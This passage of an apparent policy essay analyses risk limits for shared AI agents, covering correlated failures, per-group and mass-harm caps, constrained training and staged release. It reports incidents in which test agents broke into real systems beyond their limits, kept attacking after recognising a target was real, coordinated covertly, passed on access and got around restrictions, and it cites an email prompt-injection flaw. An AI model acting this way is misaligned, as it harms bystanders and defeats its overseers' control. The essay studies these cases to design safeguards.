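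Anthropic's security tests provide a real example of copies failing together. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the three break-ins found in Anthropic's first search to six test runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Four of the six were runs of one model, Opus 4.7, against one company, whose website happened to share a name with the test's fictional target. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but that never made it stop. The runs shared a scenario as well as a model, so the shared policy is only part of the explanation. But an average over runs would count them as four unrelated errors.

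Copies can also influence each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately left messages for one another in a shared software store. They divided up the work, passed on the access they had gained and sometimes adopted each other's goals. Testing one agent alone would miss risks that arise this way.

### Long tasks, attackers and changing use

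An agent that takes many steps has many chances to go wrong. If each step independently has a probability p of a harmful error, the probability of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, the risk is about 4% for a 40-step task and 63% for a 1,000-step task. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, a test model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. If each scan had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful scan would be 59%.

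The formula is only a starting point, because errors within a task are rarely independent. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions. OpenAI's incident suggests that the risk also rises when an agent gets stuck. Of the 898 tasks in its security test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to appear there. Giving an agent an acceptable way to abandon a task may therefore prevent more harm than making every step slightly safer.

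Attackers cause a different problem because they choose which situations the agent faces. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, now patched, that let a specially written email make the assistant expose private data without the user clicking on anything. Suppose 30% of such attacks succeed, the lowest rate TAS achieved for any group of attacks on Agent Security Bench. If hostile emails appear in one task per million, 2 billion tasks a year will include 600 successful attacks. If attackers notice the weakness and hostile emails appear in one task per thousand, there will be 600,000. The agent's policy is the same in both cases, so a test of average cost before release would not have predicted the increase.

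### People who never chose the agent

A limit on harm per user can miss people who are not users. In another of Anthropic's incidents, its Mythos 5 model published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials it obtained there to get further into the company's systems. The model had no information about the company when it published the package. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

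OpenAI's agents reached a similar range of bystanders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, besides Hugging Face, the agents entered an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user's account at a service OpenAI did not name.

Both companies were running tests with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic says the protections on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. The incidents therefore can't show how often agents harm bystanders in ordinary use, but they do show that agents can harm people nobody would have thought to include in an average.

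Suppose an agent with 10 million users breaks into 100 small companies a year, out of 10,000 that it often comes across. That is one break-in per 100,000 users, but each company faces a 1 in 100 risk. If the number of users doubled with break-ins still at 100, the rate per user would halve without any change in the risk to each company.

### Losses of money and privacy

Most of the harm in these incidents was to data and security, whereas the British and Dutch limits apply to deaths. No yearly limit on stolen savings or leaked records is as widely accepted.

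One way to set a financial limit is to convert the limit on deaths into money. At £1.65 million per death, the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year corresponds to an expected loss of £165 per person. But because an expected loss is an average, this limit would treat a £165 loss for everyone the same as a £165,000 loss for one person in a thousand. A limit on the yearly chance of losing more than a month's income would protect people better, although someone would still have to decide what chance is acceptable.

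Financial losses also differ from privacy losses because a developer can refund them. If a developer had to compensate every victim in full, an expected-cost budget would be a reasonable way to control small financial losses. Nobody can restore a person's privacy after a leak of medical records, so the case for capping each person's risk is stronger for privacy.

### Minimising total harm

There are at least four positions on how to combine the criteria. They come mostly from work on other hazards, so applying them to shared agents involves some reconstruction. Evans and Verlander's rule of minimising expected disutility becomes the first position if every death counts equally. For an agent, the argument would be:

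1. A given harm matters equally, whoever suffers it and however many others suffer at the same time.
2. A developer can estimate expected harm well enough to rank its options.
3. The developer should therefore choose the option with the least expected harm, after subtracting any harm the agent prevents.

Deployment B's vulnerable users could reject the first premise because it would let them face a 1 in 500 risk as long as the total was low. A defender can reply that minimising the total would usually protect them anyway. At £50 a user, the pharmacist's check would prevent ten deaths in B for £500,000, which is excellent value.

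That reply depends on the price of the check. If it cost £5,000 a user, each death prevented would cost £5 million, three times the British value. A developer that weighed deaths against money at that value would then leave the vulnerable users unprotected, so this position reliably protects a minority only when the protection is cheap.

### Capping each person's risk first

Hansson's right against imposed risk and Frick's version of contractualism both support a personal cap, although neither philosopher was writing about AI agents. Adapted to agents, the argument has four steps:

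1. Anyone who exposes a person to a risk owes that person a justification.
2. Benefits to other people can't justify a large risk to someone who gains little.
3. A person's risk is the risk of the groups that someone could place them in beforehand.
4. No group's risk may therefore exceed a cap, and developers may compare total harm only among options that respect it.

Such a cap favours the fourth deployment, with 50 expected deaths a year, over B, with 20, and a critic could object to that. But a developer would rarely have to choose between the two. It could keep B and stop the agent from ordering medicines for the 10,000 vulnerable users, which would prevent all 20 deaths if those users had a safe alternative.

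If users' only alternative was more dangerous, Hansson's exception for risks in a person's own interest would let them keep the service. Bystanders get nothing from the agent, so the exception doesn't apply to them, and the case for a strict cap is clearest for the risk they face.

### Layering the criteria

Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines caps on individual risk, a limit on large accidents and a duty to take reasonably practicable precautions. It already applies that duty to AI at work. Extending all three layers to consumer agents is a reconstruction, based on these premises:

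1. People can object to bearing too much of the risk, to a disaster that harms many at once, and to harm that someone could easily have prevented.
2. A limit on the average can't answer these objections, since A, B and C all have the same average.
3. An agent therefore needs a cap for each group, a cap on mass harm, and a duty to keep reducing risk below both caps.

The main difficulty is that testing the cap on mass harm directly would take about 15,000 years without an accident. A developer can instead meet the cap by limiting how many tasks one fault can affect, just as a chemical company can limit the size of a possible disaster by storing less poison. The developer then needs evidence that the restriction works, which is much easier to get.

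Of the four positions, layering suits a shared agent best because such an agent can easily produce the patterns in B and C. Layering could still block a service that would save lives overall. The Executive's allowance for exceptional reasons reduces that problem, but a regulator would have to use it sparingly for the caps to have any effect.

### Forbidding some actions outright

Touzet and colleagues want deterministic guarantees against the worst outcomes of advanced AI, and probabilistic assessment alongside them. Ziosi and colleagues give an example of such a goal from product safety: "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Applied to an agent's individual actions, the argument would be:

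1. Some harms are so large or irreversible that no ordinary benefit justifies them.
2. Estimates of how often they would happen are too weak to rely on.
3. Developers can block the actions that lead to them.
4. They should therefore forbid those actions and use probabilities only for the rest.

The third premise is the weakest, because a rule that depends on the agent's own understanding fails when that understanding is wrong. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then wrongly convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published it.

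Defenders of the position would put the barrier outside the model, where the agent's beliefs don't matter. This is an improvement, but such barriers also fail. A configuration mistake had left Anthropic's test machines connected to the internet, and OpenAI's agents exploited security flaws to get around their restrictions. Prohibitions are therefore valuable precautions, but they work better as part of the layered approach than as a replacement for it.

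### From criteria to constraints

A developer could write the two caps of the layered approach as constraints on an agent that maximises expected reward:

E[C | group g] ≤ d_g for every group g,

P(N ≥ n) ≤ F_n for each chosen n.

Here d_g is the limit on expected cost per task for group g, N is the number of people harmed in a year, and F_n is the highest acceptable probability that N reaches n. Under a third rule, the British test of gross disproportion, the developer may not use up spare risk budget when a cheap precaution exists.

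With the British figures, B fails the first constraint and C fails the second. A meets both, but its developer still has to adopt cheap precautions. For a larger service, n has to be well above the number of deaths in an ordinary year. If A had 100 million users, it would cause about 200 deaths a year and fail a limit set at n = 50, even though no single fault killed more than one person.

| Constraint | What training can do | What the operator has to do |
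|---|---|---|
| Limit for each group | Put a separate price on harm to each group | Identify the groups, and withdraw features from any group above its limit |
| Limit on harm in a year | Make faults less common | Restrict how far one fault can spread |
| No use of spare budget when a precaution is cheap | Keep the price of harm above a minimum | Look for precautions outside the model, such as human checks |

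The group limit is the easiest to use in training. The Lagrangian method can give each group its own multiplier, so that training maximises

E[R] − Σ λ_g(E[C | g] − d_g).

Harm to one group then raises the penalty for harming that group, and safe treatment of everyone else can't lower it. The developer should still count every safe response as zero harm, or safe responses could offset harmful ones within a group (safety compensation).

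To find d_g, the developer divides the yearly limit by the number of tasks per year. At 200 tasks a year, a yearly limit of 10⁻⁴ becomes 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per task. For people who delegate 2,000 tasks a year, the per-task limit has to be ten times stricter.

Deaths are too rare to train on directly, so the developer would need a more common warning sign, such as wrong medicine orders. If one wrong order in 1,000 is fatal, the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per task allows 5 × 10⁻⁴ wrong orders per task. By the rule of three, about 6,000 trials without a wrong order would support the claim that the agent meets this limit for a group, although the number of trials depends on the assumed death rate.

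Training can't enforce a group limit for people who are missing from the data. Before the moment of publication, Mythos 5's run contained no mention of the security company that a cost model could have used. Bystanders therefore depend more on permission limits, such as blocking internet access that a task doesn't need. Qi and colleagues recommend giving an agent's tools the fewest permissions they need and restricting which credentials they can use.

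The operator mostly has to enforce the limit on yearly harm, because training scores one run at a time. The operator can release a new version in stages and cap the number of tasks it handles before anyone checks the results. With a cap of 2.5 million tasks, C's faulty update would cause an expected 25 deaths and would be very unlikely to cause 50.

Staged release works only if someone acts on the warnings. Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, about two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop.

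An operator can also set limits across all copies of the agent. For example, it could cap the total that the agents may pay to new recipients in an hour, or suspend medicine orders if the number of suspicious ones suddenly rises. Such limits can catch a fault shared by the copies that looks harmless in any single run. But attackers could trigger them deliberately to shut the service down, and patients may still need their medicines, so the operator would need people ready to take over.

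The rule about spare budget applies to precautions such as ChatGPT's safety summaries, which are part of OpenAI's work on recognising risks that become clear only over time. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses with and without the summaries. If the summaries also need little computing power, the rule would require them even in a service already within its limits.

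Using several different models reduces the size of an accident but can increase the number of accidents. Suppose C's developer divided its users equally among ten models whose updates failed independently, each with the original probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. A faulty update would kill 2,000 people instead of 20,000, but the yearly chance of at least one faulty update would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. Expected deaths would still be 20 a year, but the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more would rise from five times the British limit to about 50 times. A regulator that wants to encourage variety should therefore set limits at several values of n.

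The models also have to fail independently, which is hard to arrange even with different suppliers. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that agents built on Mythos 5 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both took unauthorised actions during security tests. These incidents don't prove a common cause, but an operator would be unwise to multiply the two models' failure rates to estimate how often both would fail together.
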